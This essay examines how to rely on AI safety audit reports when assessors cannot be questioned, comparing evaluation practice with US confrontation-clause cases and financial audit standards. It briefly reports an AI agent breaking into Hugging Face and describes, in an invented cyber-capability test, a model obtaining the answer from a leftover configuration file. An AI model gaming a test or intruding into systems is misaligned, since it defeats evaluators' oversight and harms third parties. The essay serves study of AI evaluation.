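# Relying on AI safety audit reports when the assessors cannot be questioned

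## What does an AI safety audit report rest on, and why might nobody be able to explain it?

An AI safety audit report records what an assessor, who may be a person or a team, found when testing an AI system or examining the company that built it, so that other people can act on the findings. A regulator may use it to judge whether a developer has kept to the law, an insurer to set a premium, and a court to decide whether a company took reasonable care. A reviewer is anyone who took no part in the assessment and must later decide whether to rely on the report.

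A reviewer who doubts a finding normally asks the assessor about it. Sometimes nobody can answer, because the assessor has left, has promised to keep silent, or worked for an organization that has since closed. The reviewer then has only the written findings and any records behind them.

### Evaluations, audits and their readers

The word "audit" has no settled meaning in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, and verification as confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a stated amount of training compute. In an audit, as the paper uses the term, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a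 standard. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses "audit" more narrowly, for a formal process of evaluating a model.

If a developer claims that its model refuses to help with weapons, an evaluation measures how often the model refuses. An audit in the fuller sense would also check whether the tested model is the one on sale and whether the company's figures match its records.

An audit has to meet stricter requirements in older industries than in AI. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) points out that aerospace certification requires independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the level where the fault would occur. Much of what is called auditing in AI lacks that independence. Brundage and colleagues think that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of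 2025, although they count a few early reviews as audits at a modest level of assurance. So in practice, an "audit report" on an AI system is often the write-up of one or more evaluations.

Developers write many of these reports themselves, usually as system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and risks. Others come from non-profits such as METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own, or from government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The intended readers include investors, insurers, corporate customers and policymakers, but the actual readership seems to be narrower. Most of the ten experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed worked on evaluations or on policy about them, and the interviewees described a technical audience, with policymakers short of time and reading at a high level. Someone who reads this way relies on every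 choice the assessor made in reaching the conclusion, without seeing those choices.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer hires a small non-profit to find out whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks without human help. The example is invented, but its gaps are common.

The assessor begins with 60 candidate tasks, each a simulated network with a secret string hidden in it, and keeps 40. She drops some because the simulation was faulty and others because no model made progress on them in a pilot. Her report describes the 40. Such reports usually don't mention the dropped tasks, although leaving out the hardest tasks raises a score and leaving out the easiest lowers it.

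The developer then supplies a checkpoint, a saved state of the model at one point in its training, and replaces it a week later with a newer one. The assessor repeats a few tasks, sees no difference and carries on. Readers learn the model's name, but rarely that a single figure comes from two checkpoints. Even the name may be uncertain. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single model that appears in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

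The report also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and collects its answers. The assessor's harness allows 100 actions per attempt. Several early runs hit that limit in the middle of a promising attack, so she raises it to 200. The report may include the final limit, but it probably won't include her reason for the change or her suspicion that 300 would have helped further.

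She also works on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Over three days she tries four sets of instructions, and the score rises with each one until the deadline forces her to stop. If she reports only the best instructions, a reviewer will take the score as a measurement of the model's ability. She knows it is better read as a lower bound, because it was still rising when she stopped.

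The score depends on the number of attempts and how they are counted. The assessor gives the model five attempts at each of 40 tasks, and 24 of the 200 runs succeed, spread over 12 tasks. If a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the score is 12 out of 40, or 30%. If every run counts separately, it is 24 out of 200, or 12%. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is about 67% when *p* is 0.2 and *k* is 5. A careful assessor states the counting rule, because the percentage has no definite meaning without it.

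A script scores each task by checking whether the model returned the secret string. When she reads the transcripts, the stored records of what the model wrote and did in each run, she sees that the model also returned the string in three more tasks, after finding it in a configuration file that the task's designers had left behind. She counts these as failures. If she had counted them as successes, the score would have been 37.5%. She may note this decision in her working papers, her own record of what she did and why, or it may exist only in her memory.

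Ten more runs ended when the simulated server crashed. She discarded and repeated them, which is common practice and sensible if the crashes were random. But in two of the ten, the model's own attack had crashed the server. A reader interested in accidental damage would want to know that, and the final table gives no sign of it.

The assessor writes that the model solved 30% of realistic network attacks and does not yet give substantial help to a skilled attacker. The 30% comes from a spreadsheet. The judgment about skilled attackers comes from the many hours she spent reading transcripts, in which she saw where the model got stuck and formed a view on whether a human partner could have helped it continue. The report gives no numerical threshold for "substantial" help.

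Much of this is hard to recover later because it concerns decisions made during the work. When Reuel and colleagues designed a standard format for reporting evaluations, they did not include fields for pilot runs, commitments made before the test, or changes made during it. They wanted only items likely to appear in published documents, and left the rest to other mechanisms such as preregistration, in which researchers file their plan before they begin.

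### What published reports contain

*Audit Cards* gives the most direct evidence of what assessors write down. Staufer and colleagues read 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside organisations. They scored each report on nine components, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The scores measure only how thoroughly a report described the work, so a team that said nobody had reviewed its work, and justified this, could still earn a 2 for review.

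| Component | What a full account covers | Mean score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Constraints on what the findings support | 1.30 |
| Scope | The object, aim and type of the evaluation | 1.25 |
| Procedures | The set-up and the meaning of the scores | 1.15 |
| Justifications | Reasons for the choice of methods | 1.10 |
| Review | Independent checks and routes for corrections | 1.10 |
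| Assessor identity | Expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | Premises that link the test to the real world | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | Level of access, time, computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the assessor was chosen and paid | 0.15 |

The reports score fairly well on scope and procedures. They score low on the circumstances of the work, which a reviewer would otherwise ask the assessor about. Only 7 of the 20 reports specified the access and resources behind the evaluation, and none did so comprehensively. Only 3 gave any details about conflicts of interest, contracts or how the organisation chose its assessors, and those details mostly concerned people hired to perform the tasks as a human baseline.

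None of the 20 reports stated when its findings would expire. An assessor could state, for instance, that the findings lapse if the developer trains the model further or changes a component of the system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment. A reviewer reading such a report a year later has to work out alone whether its findings still hold.

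The sample is small and the scale is coarse. The sample also mixes outside assessors' reports with developers' technical papers, which were never meant to serve as audits. Even so, average scores varied widely, from 0.22 for reports on models by Mistral and DeepSeek to 1.44 for Google's paper on Gemini 1.5. Another Google document from the same month scored 0.56, so the same company could write a fairly full account and a thin one at almost the same time.

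Later surveys show no clear improvement, though none repeats the *Audit Cards* scoring. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that the average transparency score of major developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. They had changed the indicators and added companies in between, so part of the fall may come from the change in measurement. They also found that developers publish many evaluations but often explain little about their methods and give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, developers sometimes did not name the outside evaluators they used, which prevents reviewers from questioning those evaluators.

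Reuel and colleagues (June 2026) examined more than 100,000 published benchmark results, where a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so a reviewer has no second source to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Many safety findings start out as benchmark scores, though a good audit report may describe its tests far better than a leaderboard does.

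### Losing the people, the evidence or the model

An audit report rests on the people who did the work, the evidence they gathered, and the model they tested. Any of these can become unavailable, and each loss needs a different remedy.

If the assessor in the invented example is gone but her transcripts and working papers remain, a reviewer can find the ten discarded runs, read them, and ask another expert whether she was right to discard them. If the records are gone but she remains, she can explain her choices, but she is unlikely to remember 210 runs accurately. A reviewer would do better to have the tests run again, provided that the same model still exists. If the developer has withdrawn or altered the model, nobody can repeat the original test, but a second person can still score the old transcripts. If both the assessor and the records are gone, the only check left is to run the tests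 again. If the model is gone too, the reviewer has little more than the sentence she wrote in the report.

The people who could explain a safety audit report may leave the company or move to different work within it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that only three of the ten contributors to a December 2023 OpenAI research announcement, excluding administrative and communications staff, were still at the company by May 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, had become an intern in a group working on healthcare. His predecessor had moved to research on AI reasoning. A reviewer inside the company could presumably still ask either of them, but an outside reviewer might not even learn that the post had changed hands, since OpenAI had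 announced neither move.

After a team closes, many of its members may still be reachable and remember their own part of the work, but nobody has a duty to answer for the whole. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and said that other research groups would carry on the work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Both of the team's leaders left that same week. This was a research team, but the closure of an auditor would create the same difficulty.

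Confidentiality terms can stop people from answering a reviewer's questions even when they are easy to find and know the answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said that he gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company. Outside assessors accept limits too, usually in contracts that the public never sees. One set of terms became public in November 2026, when Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, agreed to assess OpenAI's systems from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Apollo's summary of the terms. Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

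An AI model may also do part of the assessment. For their transparency index, Wan and colleagues used AI agents to help search for information about companies, and a human team member reviewed every item the agents retrieved. That review catches wrong items but does much less to catch documents the agents left out. If the developer later withdraws the model behind such an agent, nobody can repeat the search with it to see what it tends to miss. Even while the model is available, an explanation it writes months later is new output and may not match whatever produced the original result.

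### The dismissals at OpenAI

The remaining way is dismissal, which can remove someone who could explain the records without removing the people who wrote the report. On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, published a letter about their dismissal from OpenAI the week before. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two non-profits that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Outside investigators would ordinarily ask a technical contact what a log entry means or why a record breaks off.

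The two sides give different reasons. OpenAI said in a statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

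Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. A fuller Wall Street Journal account, published by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reported that OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal design of its models, and that its security staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI said that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was not the sole reason for the firings. Wang said OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had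 asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI's public statement gave no details, so outsiders cannot check either version.

The effect on a reviewer of the Hugging Face report is the same whichever version is right. METR and Redwood kept operating, and their investigators could still answer questions about how they had chosen and read the logs. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, but it continued to work with OpenAI and signed a new assessment agreement with the company in November. The gap is on OpenAI's side, in explaining how its systems had produced those logs. Korbak can still answer questions, and has spoken to reporters, but he now has to rely on memory and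 respect any confidentiality duties he still has.

Other employees might fill that gap if they are willing. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. OpenAI says that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the letter in which the three asked the company to set out how employees may work with such organisations, so that nobody has to guess what is allowed.

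## How do courts and tribunals treat a report when its author does not testify?

Courts have dealt with absent authors for much longer than AI regulators have, mostly in cases about forensic laboratories. For example, an analyst tests a powder or a blood sample, signs a report, and leaves the laboratory before the trial. The prosecutor then wants to give the jury the report or have one of the analyst's colleagues explain it. The US Supreme Court has restricted both practices in criminal trials. Courts and tribunals allow written reports more freely in civil cases and benefits hearings.

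### What questioning can expose

In cross-examination, the opposing side's lawyer questions a witness under oath. In his majority opinion in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), a U.S. Supreme Court case involving cocaine, Justice Scalia explained what cross-examination can reveal about a laboratory report.

The worst possibility is fraud, and Scalia pointed to documented cases of "drylabbing", in which analysts reported results from tests they had never run. An analyst who has invented a result may withdraw it under oath, and one who expects to be questioned has less reason to invent it. Analysts may also take shortcuts, which is a milder problem. Scalia quoted a National Academy of Sciences study which found that law enforcement agencies run most forensic laboratories and that analysts sometimes face pressure to abandon proper methods for expediency.

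Honest mistakes can be just as hard to detect in a written report. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court described a Colorado laboratory that produced at least 206 flawed blood-alcohol readings in three years. An analyst had added the wrong amount of a chemical to the samples, which made the machine read too high. Someone who saw only one of those readings would have had no reason to doubt it.

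A short report may also leave out the judgment behind its conclusion. The certificates in Melendez-Diaz's case stated only that the substance contained cocaine. He did not know which tests the analysts had run, or whether interpreting the results took skills they might have lacked. The assessor in the invented network-attack example similarly did not define what she meant by "substantial help".

The justices acknowledged some limits of questioning. An honest analyst will give the same answer in court as on paper. In *Bullcoming*, the majority accepted that the analyst probably would not remember one blood test among so many, but lawyers could still have asked about his skill, care and truthfulness. Questioning therefore seems better for judging an analyst's reliability than for establishing what happened during a particular test. Establishing what happened requires records, and financial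 auditors have a rule that oral explanation cannot replace them.

Justice Kennedy, who dissented in *Melendez-Diaz*, thought a new test would find scientific errors better than cross-examination. The bags of cocaine were in court, and Melendez-Diaz had never asked to test them. Scalia conceded that there may sometimes be better ways to check a result. But he noted that nobody can repeat an autopsy or a breath test, and that samples for other tests often go missing or degrade.

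### Certificates and colleagues

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives the accused in a criminal case the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". For more than two decades before *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), judges could admit an absent witness's statement if they found it reliable enough. The Supreme Court ended that approach in *Crawford*. It reasoned that the amendment requires evidence to be tested by cross-examination, and that a judge may not skip this test because the evidence looks trustworthy. Prosecutors can now use an absent witness's statement only if the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to question her.

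This rule covers "testimonial hearsay". Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Under the test that most of the justices have used, a statement is testimonial if its primary purpose was to create evidence for a prosecution.

In Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts, prosecutors used three sworn certificates to prove the content of a seized substance and called nobody from the laboratory to testify. Massachusetts law allowed this. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the analysts were witnesses and that the defendant had a right to question them. The state argued that he could have summoned them himself. The majority replied that a summons is useless when a witness is unavailable or refuses to appear, and that the prosecution has a duty to present its own witnesses.

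In his dissent, Kennedy asked who counted as "the analyst." In a routine drug test, one person may prepare the sample and run the machine, a second interpret the printout, a third calibrate the machine, and a fourth certify that everyone followed procedure. Any of them could introduce an error. The majority answered that not everyone who handles the evidence has to appear. The prosecution decides which steps it needs to prove, but any testimony it offers on those steps must be live if the defendant objects. An AI evaluation raises the same difficulty, since one engineer may build the harness and another score the transcripts.

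The dissenters also feared that trials would stall while analysts travelled from court to court. Scalia doubted this because nearly 95% of convictions came from guilty pleas, and defendants who do go to trial seldom want an expert to repeat damaging findings aloud. Many states also had "notice-and-demand" laws, under which the prosecution announces that it will use a report and the defendant then has a fixed period to demand that the analyst testify.

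Two years later, in *Bullcoming*, the Court considered whether a colleague could testify in the analyst's place. Curtis Caylor, an analyst in New Mexico, had measured Donald Bullcoming's blood alcohol at 0.21 grams per hundred millilitres, above the 0.16 threshold for aggravated drunk driving. On the day of the trial, the prosecution announced that Caylor had recently gone on unpaid leave but did not say why. Gerasimos Razatos, a scientist from the same laboratory, testified instead. He knew the machine and the procedures but had neither watched nor reviewed the test. The state's supreme court considered him an adequate substitute because it thought Caylor had merely copied a number from a machine.

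The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, again by five to four. Caylor had certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that its number matched the form, and that he had followed the protocol. By leaving the remarks section blank, he had also indicated that nothing had gone wrong. None of this appears in a machine's output, and Razatos could not vouch for any of it. He also did not know why Caylor was on leave, which might have mattered to the jury if the reason was incompetence or dishonesty. In a part of her opinion that only Scalia joined, Justice Ginsburg added that the state could easily have avoided the problem by asking Razatos to retest the stored sample and testify about his own result.

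Kennedy, dissenting again, called requiring Caylor to testify a "hollow formality". The laboratory tested samples in batches of 40 to 60, and numbered them so that analysts did not know whose blood they were testing until they had finished. As many as seven analysts might work on one sample. The jury had convicted even after hearing Razatos admit what he did not know.

Justice Sotomayor voted with the majority but listed several situations that the decision did not settle, and two of them have close parallels in AI audits. In one, a supervisor who watched the test testifies about it. In the other, the prosecution introduces a machine's raw output, with an expert to explain it, but leaves out the analyst's own statements. A transcript of a model's test run is something like raw output, but the assessor's account of which runs she discarded, and why, is much more like Caylor's certificate.

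In *Williams v. Illinois* (2012), the substitute witness, state analyst Sandra Lambatos, gave her own opinion. Police had sent swabs from a rape victim to a private laboratory, which returned a DNA profile. Lambatos searched a police database and matched the profile to Sandy Williams. The prosecution chose not to call the private laboratory's analyst, so Lambatos told the court that the profile came from the victim's swabs, although she had no first-hand knowledge of this.

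Four justices found this acceptable because they thought she had mentioned the other laboratory's finding only to explain her own reasoning. The other five thought her opinion had value only if the finding was true. But one of the five, Justice Thomas, considered the private laboratory's report too informal to be testimonial, so Williams lost. No majority agreed on a reason, and lower courts split. NC Criminal Law's *U.S. Supreme Court Curtails Substitute Analyst Testimony* (2024) lists North Carolina and Arizona among the jurisdictions that generally kept allowing substitute analysts to testify.

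### *Smith v. Arizona*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) settled the question that *Williams* had left unclear. In December 2019, officers searching a property in Yuma County found Jason Smith in a shed with a large quantity of what looked like drugs. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at the state crime laboratory, tested eight items, typed notes on how she had weighed and tested each one, and signed a short report of her findings. She then left the laboratory, and the state never explained why. Three weeks before the trial, the prosecution replaced her with a "substitute expert", Greggory Longoni, and said in its filing that it expected him to reach the same conclusion.

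Longoni had no earlier connection with the case. He read Rast's records and told the jury which tests she had run on each item. On one item, she had done a microscopic examination and a chemical colour test. The prosecutor asked whether Rast had run a "blank", a check that the equipment was clean, and Longoni answered, "According to the notes, yes." He then gave his "independent opinion" that the item was a usable quantity of marijuana, as Rast had also concluded.

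Arizona's courts accepted this because state evidence law lets experts explain the basis of their opinions. They reasoned that the jury heard Rast's statements only as background to Longoni's thinking. Justice Kagan rejected the argument, reasoning that if an expert repeats an absent analyst's statement to support his opinion, and only a true statement would support it, the prosecution is using the statement as proof.

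The easiest way to apply the test is to suppose that the statement is false. If Rast had never run the colour test, Longoni would have had no reason to think that the item was marijuana. His training qualified him to say what a positive result means, but only Rast knew whether there had been one.

Sometimes a statement is useful even if it is false. Kagan gave the example of *Tennessee v. Street* (1985), in which a murder defendant claimed that a sheriff had read him an accomplice's confession and forced him to repeat it. The prosecution introduced the accomplice's confession to show how much it differed from the defendant's. That comparison worked whether or not the accomplice had told the truth.

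Kagan's test is also a good way to check how independent a second opinion on an AI model is. Suppose an expert reads the invented network-attack report and agrees that the model is weak because it solved only 12 of 40 tasks. Her opinion depends on the assessor having counted correctly and discarded the right runs. If she instead reads all 210 transcripts and scores them herself, her opinion depends far less on the assessor's word. She still has to trust that the set is complete and that the transcripts came from the right model.

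A substitute expert can still give useful testimony after *Smith*. Longoni could describe from his own knowledge how the laboratory normally tested drugs and kept track of samples, and he had done so elsewhere in his testimony. An outside expert could explain general forensic techniques or what accreditation requires. Either could answer a hypothetical question, such as what a substance would be if a certain test had come out positive. The prosecution would then have to prove separately that the test had come out positive.

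Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed with the outcome but thought the test would do great damage to evidence law. He wrote that courts had given up compulsory hypothetical questions because lawyers abused them and jurors could not follow them. One such question ran to 83 pages of transcript. He would have kept the existing practice, in which an expert may sometimes disclose the material behind his opinion and the judge, if asked, tells jurors to use it only in weighing that opinion. Kagan's reasoning undercuts that instruction, since jurors can hardly weigh the opinion without deciding whether the material is true. Her argument seems stronger, at least where the substitute adds nothing to the original conclusion. Even Alito thought Longoni had overstepped by telling the jury as fact that Rast had followed the laboratory's procedures.

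Seven justices joined the central holding, so it looks fairly secure. But it came from a change in the court's membership. TDCAA, an association of Texas prosecutors, pointed out that none of the five justices who had also sat in *Williams* switched sides.

The justices left open whether Rast's records were testimonial and sent that question back to the Arizona Court of Appeals. Kagan suggested looking at each document separately and asking why Rast had created it. Records a laboratory keeps mainly for accreditation or quality control would not be testimonial, nor would notes an analyst writes as reminders to herself. Under this approach, prosecutors may find it easier to use an analyst's rough notes than her signed report. Thomas would ask instead whether the documents were formal and solemn enough to be testimonial. Justice Gorsuch doubted the purpose test because a document can have several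 purposes and it is unclear whose purpose should count.

### Outside the criminal trial

The confrontation right belongs to people accused of crimes and restricts only the evidence against them. It does not bind regulators, and an agency, an insurer or a judge in a civil suit may be free to rely on a report whose author never testifies.

*Richardson v. Perales* (1971) is the leading American example. Pedro Perales, a truck driver, claimed disability benefits for a back injury. His own doctor testified at the hearing, but several other doctors who had examined him and written less favourable reports did not attend. A medical adviser who had never examined Perales explained the evidence to the official in charge, much as Longoni would later do with Rast's notes. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the written reports could be "substantial evidence" against Perales, meaning enough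 to support the decision, even though they were hearsay and contradicted live testimony.

The majority trusted these reports because the doctors had examined Perales themselves, worked in different specialties, and reached broadly consistent findings. Bringing doctors to every hearing would also have been expensive. Justice Douglas, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the procedure admitted evidence nobody had tested by cross-examination.

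Perales could have asked for a subpoena, an order requiring the doctors to attend, but he did not, and the Court made that part of its holding. In *Melendez-Diaz*, by contrast, the defendant's power to summon the analysts made no difference. Perales's missed opportunity matters for an AI regulator who wants to rely on his case, because a reviewer has no chance to question an assessor who cannot be found or is prevented from answering by a confidentiality agreement.

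Under exceptions to the hearsay rules, American courts usually admit documents that an organisation keeps in the regular course of business, along with many public records, without hearing from whoever wrote them. People have good reason to keep accurate records when their own work depends on them, but that reason is weaker when a document is meant to persuade a court. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), which Scalia discussed in *Melendez-Diaz*, the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway employee's accident report as a business record because the railway wrote such reports mainly for use in lawsuits, not for running trains, even though it wrote them routinely.

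Scalia found a similar limit in the old rules for court clerks. A clerk could certify that a copy matched the original record, but not what the record meant. If a clerk certified that he had searched for a record and found none, the defendant was entitled to question him about the search.

By this reasoning, the logs a developer keeps to run its training jobs look like ordinary business records, but a safety report it commissioned for a dispute with a regulator does not. Internal incident reports are harder to place, because staff may write them both to fix a fault and to protect the company. In American civil cases, the federal rules admit factual findings from a legally authorised government investigation unless the other side shows reason to distrust them.

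### When a party causes the absence

A party who makes a witness unavailable in order to stop her testifying cannot then object that she can't be cross-examined. Lawyers call this rule forfeiture by wrongdoing, and *Giles v. California* (2008) decided what it requires. Dwayne Giles had killed his former girlfriend, Brenda Avie, and claimed self-defence. The prosecution used a statement she had given police about three weeks before her death, saying that he had attacked her and threatened to kill her. California's courts held that Giles had lost his right to object because he was the reason she could not testify.

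The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that forfeiture applies only if the defendant acted to prevent the witness from testifying. Justice Breyer, dissenting with two others, thought it should be enough that a killer knows his victim will be unable to testify. The federal hearsay rules contain a similar exception, which also requires intent and extends to civil cases.

That intent would be hard to prove in most of the situations that keep an AI assessor from speaking. Companies sign confidentiality agreements for ordinary commercial reasons, and when they dismiss someone, the two sides often disagree about why, as they do at OpenAI. Forfeiture also works only against the party that silenced the witness. If a developer wrongfully silenced an assessor to keep her from testifying, a court could admit her critical report against the developer. A developer that wanted to use a favourable report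 would need another hearsay exception or a witness with first-hand knowledge of the tests.

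## How do financial auditors and safety regulators reuse work whose authors are gone?

Accountants often change jobs and companies often change auditors, so the profession cannot depend on anyone's memory of last year's audit. It requires auditors to document their work as they do it, in enough detail for another auditor to follow. Safety regulators have a harder task when they want to use old data from people who never worked under such a rule.

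### The experienced auditor with no earlier connection

*AS 1215*, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), governs the working papers of public companies' auditors. The file must contain enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand which procedures the team carried out, when and how extensively, what evidence the procedures produced, and what the team concluded. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. An experienced auditor here means someone who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry. The PCAOB modelled its proposed version of the experienced-auditor requirement on a General Accounting Office standard for government audits.

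The international standard, ISA 230, contains almost the same test. The Irish and Hong Kong versions, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2022) and HKICPA's *HKSA 230*, also require the file to explain the significant professional judgments behind the conclusions.

American auditors must keep the file for seven years from the date they let the company use their report. Under the international standard, the period is ordinarily at least five years. Auditors in the United States have 14 days after releasing a report to assemble the final file, and auditors in Ireland have 60 days from the report's date. After that, American auditors may add documents if they record the date, the reason and the name of whoever prepared them, but they may not delete any. The PCAOB has amended its standard, effective 15 December 2026, but kept the test and the seven-year period.

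Under both AS 1215 and ISA 230, an auditor's oral explanation is not adequate support on its own. Suppose an inspector finds no record that the team checked a large customer debt, and the auditor says she remembers checking it. Under AS 1215, she needs other persuasive evidence, though her explanation can clarify a written record.

This rule makes an author's absence less of a problem. A reviewer can follow the work without her if the file meets the standard, and her word alone would not have fixed a file that falls short. American criminal courts, by contrast, often refuse to accept a written report in place of its author's testimony.

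The file must also include some of what a reviewer would want to ask about. American auditors must keep any information they identified on a significant issue that contradicts their final conclusion, and document disagreements within the team. In the invented network-attack test, the score was still rising when the assessor ran out of time. Under an equivalent rule, she would have to record that, because it contradicts any conclusion that the score shows the model's full ability.

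Even a good audit file omits things. IAASA accepts that it is impractical for auditors to document every judgment, and it lets them discard superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. A reviewer can expect the file to explain the important choices but may never learn about a suspicion the auditor briefly considered and dropped.

### What a new auditor may take over

When a company changes auditors, PCAOB's *AS 2610* requires the new firm (the successor) to question the old one (the predecessor) before accepting the job, on matters such as management's honesty, disagreements over accounting, and the reasons for the change. The company has to give permission because the predecessor owes it confidentiality. If the company refuses or limits the answers, the successor should ask why and consider what the refusal implies. A predecessor that limits its answers, for example because of a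 lawsuit, should say so clearly.

The successor also asks to see the working papers. How much it may rely on them depends on which year it is auditing.

In an ordinary first audit, the successor gives an opinion on the current year. It still needs evidence about the opening balances, the amounts carried forward from the previous year, because a mistake in them can distort the current year's profit. The predecessor's report, papers and answers can all be part of that evidence. Later events can also provide evidence. For example, if customers pay their old bills in March, the debts recorded in December were probably real.

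ISA 510, the international standard on opening balances, takes a similar approach. *First-Year Audits*, a guide from the accounting firm Crowe, explains that the new auditor must check whether the company carried last year's closing figures forward correctly and applied its accounting policies consistently. It adds that this work is not a second audit of the earlier year.

Sometimes a company wants a second audit of an earlier year, called a re-audit. The successor auditor may use the predecessor's papers and answers to plan its work, but under the PCAOB standard they are not a sufficient basis for an opinion. The successor must gather its own evidence and take full responsibility for the conclusion. Even in an ordinary first audit, it may not cite the predecessor's work as part of the basis for its opinion.

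Some procedures are impossible to repeat because the moment has passed. Nobody can go back to 31 December and count the goods in a warehouse. The re-auditor counts them later and works backwards through the records:

*earlier stock = later count − goods received since + goods sold since*

If an auditor counts 900 units in June, and the records show that 400 arrived and 300 left between December and June, there should have been 800 in December. She then tests the delivery and sales records, because errors in them could make the December figure wrong.

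According to *Journal of Accountancy*'s *Audit Redux* (2003), a re-auditor may also use the letters in which banks and customers confirmed balances to the predecessor, if she can get copies. She must still judge whether there were enough replies, and she must follow up on missing ones. On important matters she may prefer to contact the outside parties herself, and she should get letters directly from the company's lawyers.

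According to the article, if key members of the old team have left, the re-auditor should still make reasonable efforts to find them, even at another accounting firm. Their new employer should help the re-auditor reach them, but the audited company must normally authorise them to answer.

Access to working papers can also come with restrictions. The predecessor auditor decides which papers to show, and the sample letters in AS 2610 suggest that it may show more if the successor promises not to comment to anyone on the quality of the earlier audit. The wider access may help the successor plan its work, but the promise stops it from warning others about the earlier audit. The two firms also need to agree on how the successor will use the papers. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Fines Marcum Asia $100,000 for Not Communicating Properly with Successor Audit*, the PCAOB penalised a firm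 that had handed over draft papers without such an agreement.

### Arthur Andersen in 2002

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. On 14 March 2002, US prosecutors made public an indictment accusing Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the business did not recover.

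Andersen's other clients had a problem with their old accounts as well as their new ones. A company normally publishes earlier years' figures beside the current year's, and each year needs an auditor's report. If a different firm audited the earlier year, that firm may reissue its report. PCAOB's *Adjustments to Prior-Period Financial Statements Audited by a Predecessor Auditor* (2006) explains that the old firm must first read the new accounts, compare them with the ones it audited, and get written statements from the company's managers and the new auditor, none of which a closed firm can do.

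The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted rules for Arthur Andersen's audit clients that took effect on 18 March 2002. The SEC's *Requirements for Arthur Andersen LLP Auditing Clients* (2002) let companies keep Andersen as long as it could still give certain assurances. A company that received a new Andersen report after 14 March had to file a letter saying that Andersen had vouched for its quality controls and for adequate continuity of audit staff. The SEC evidently worried that staff would leave before finishing the audits. The SEC's *Application of Requirements for Arthur Andersen Auditing Clients* (2002) clarified that companies did not need such a letter when Andersen reissued an older report.

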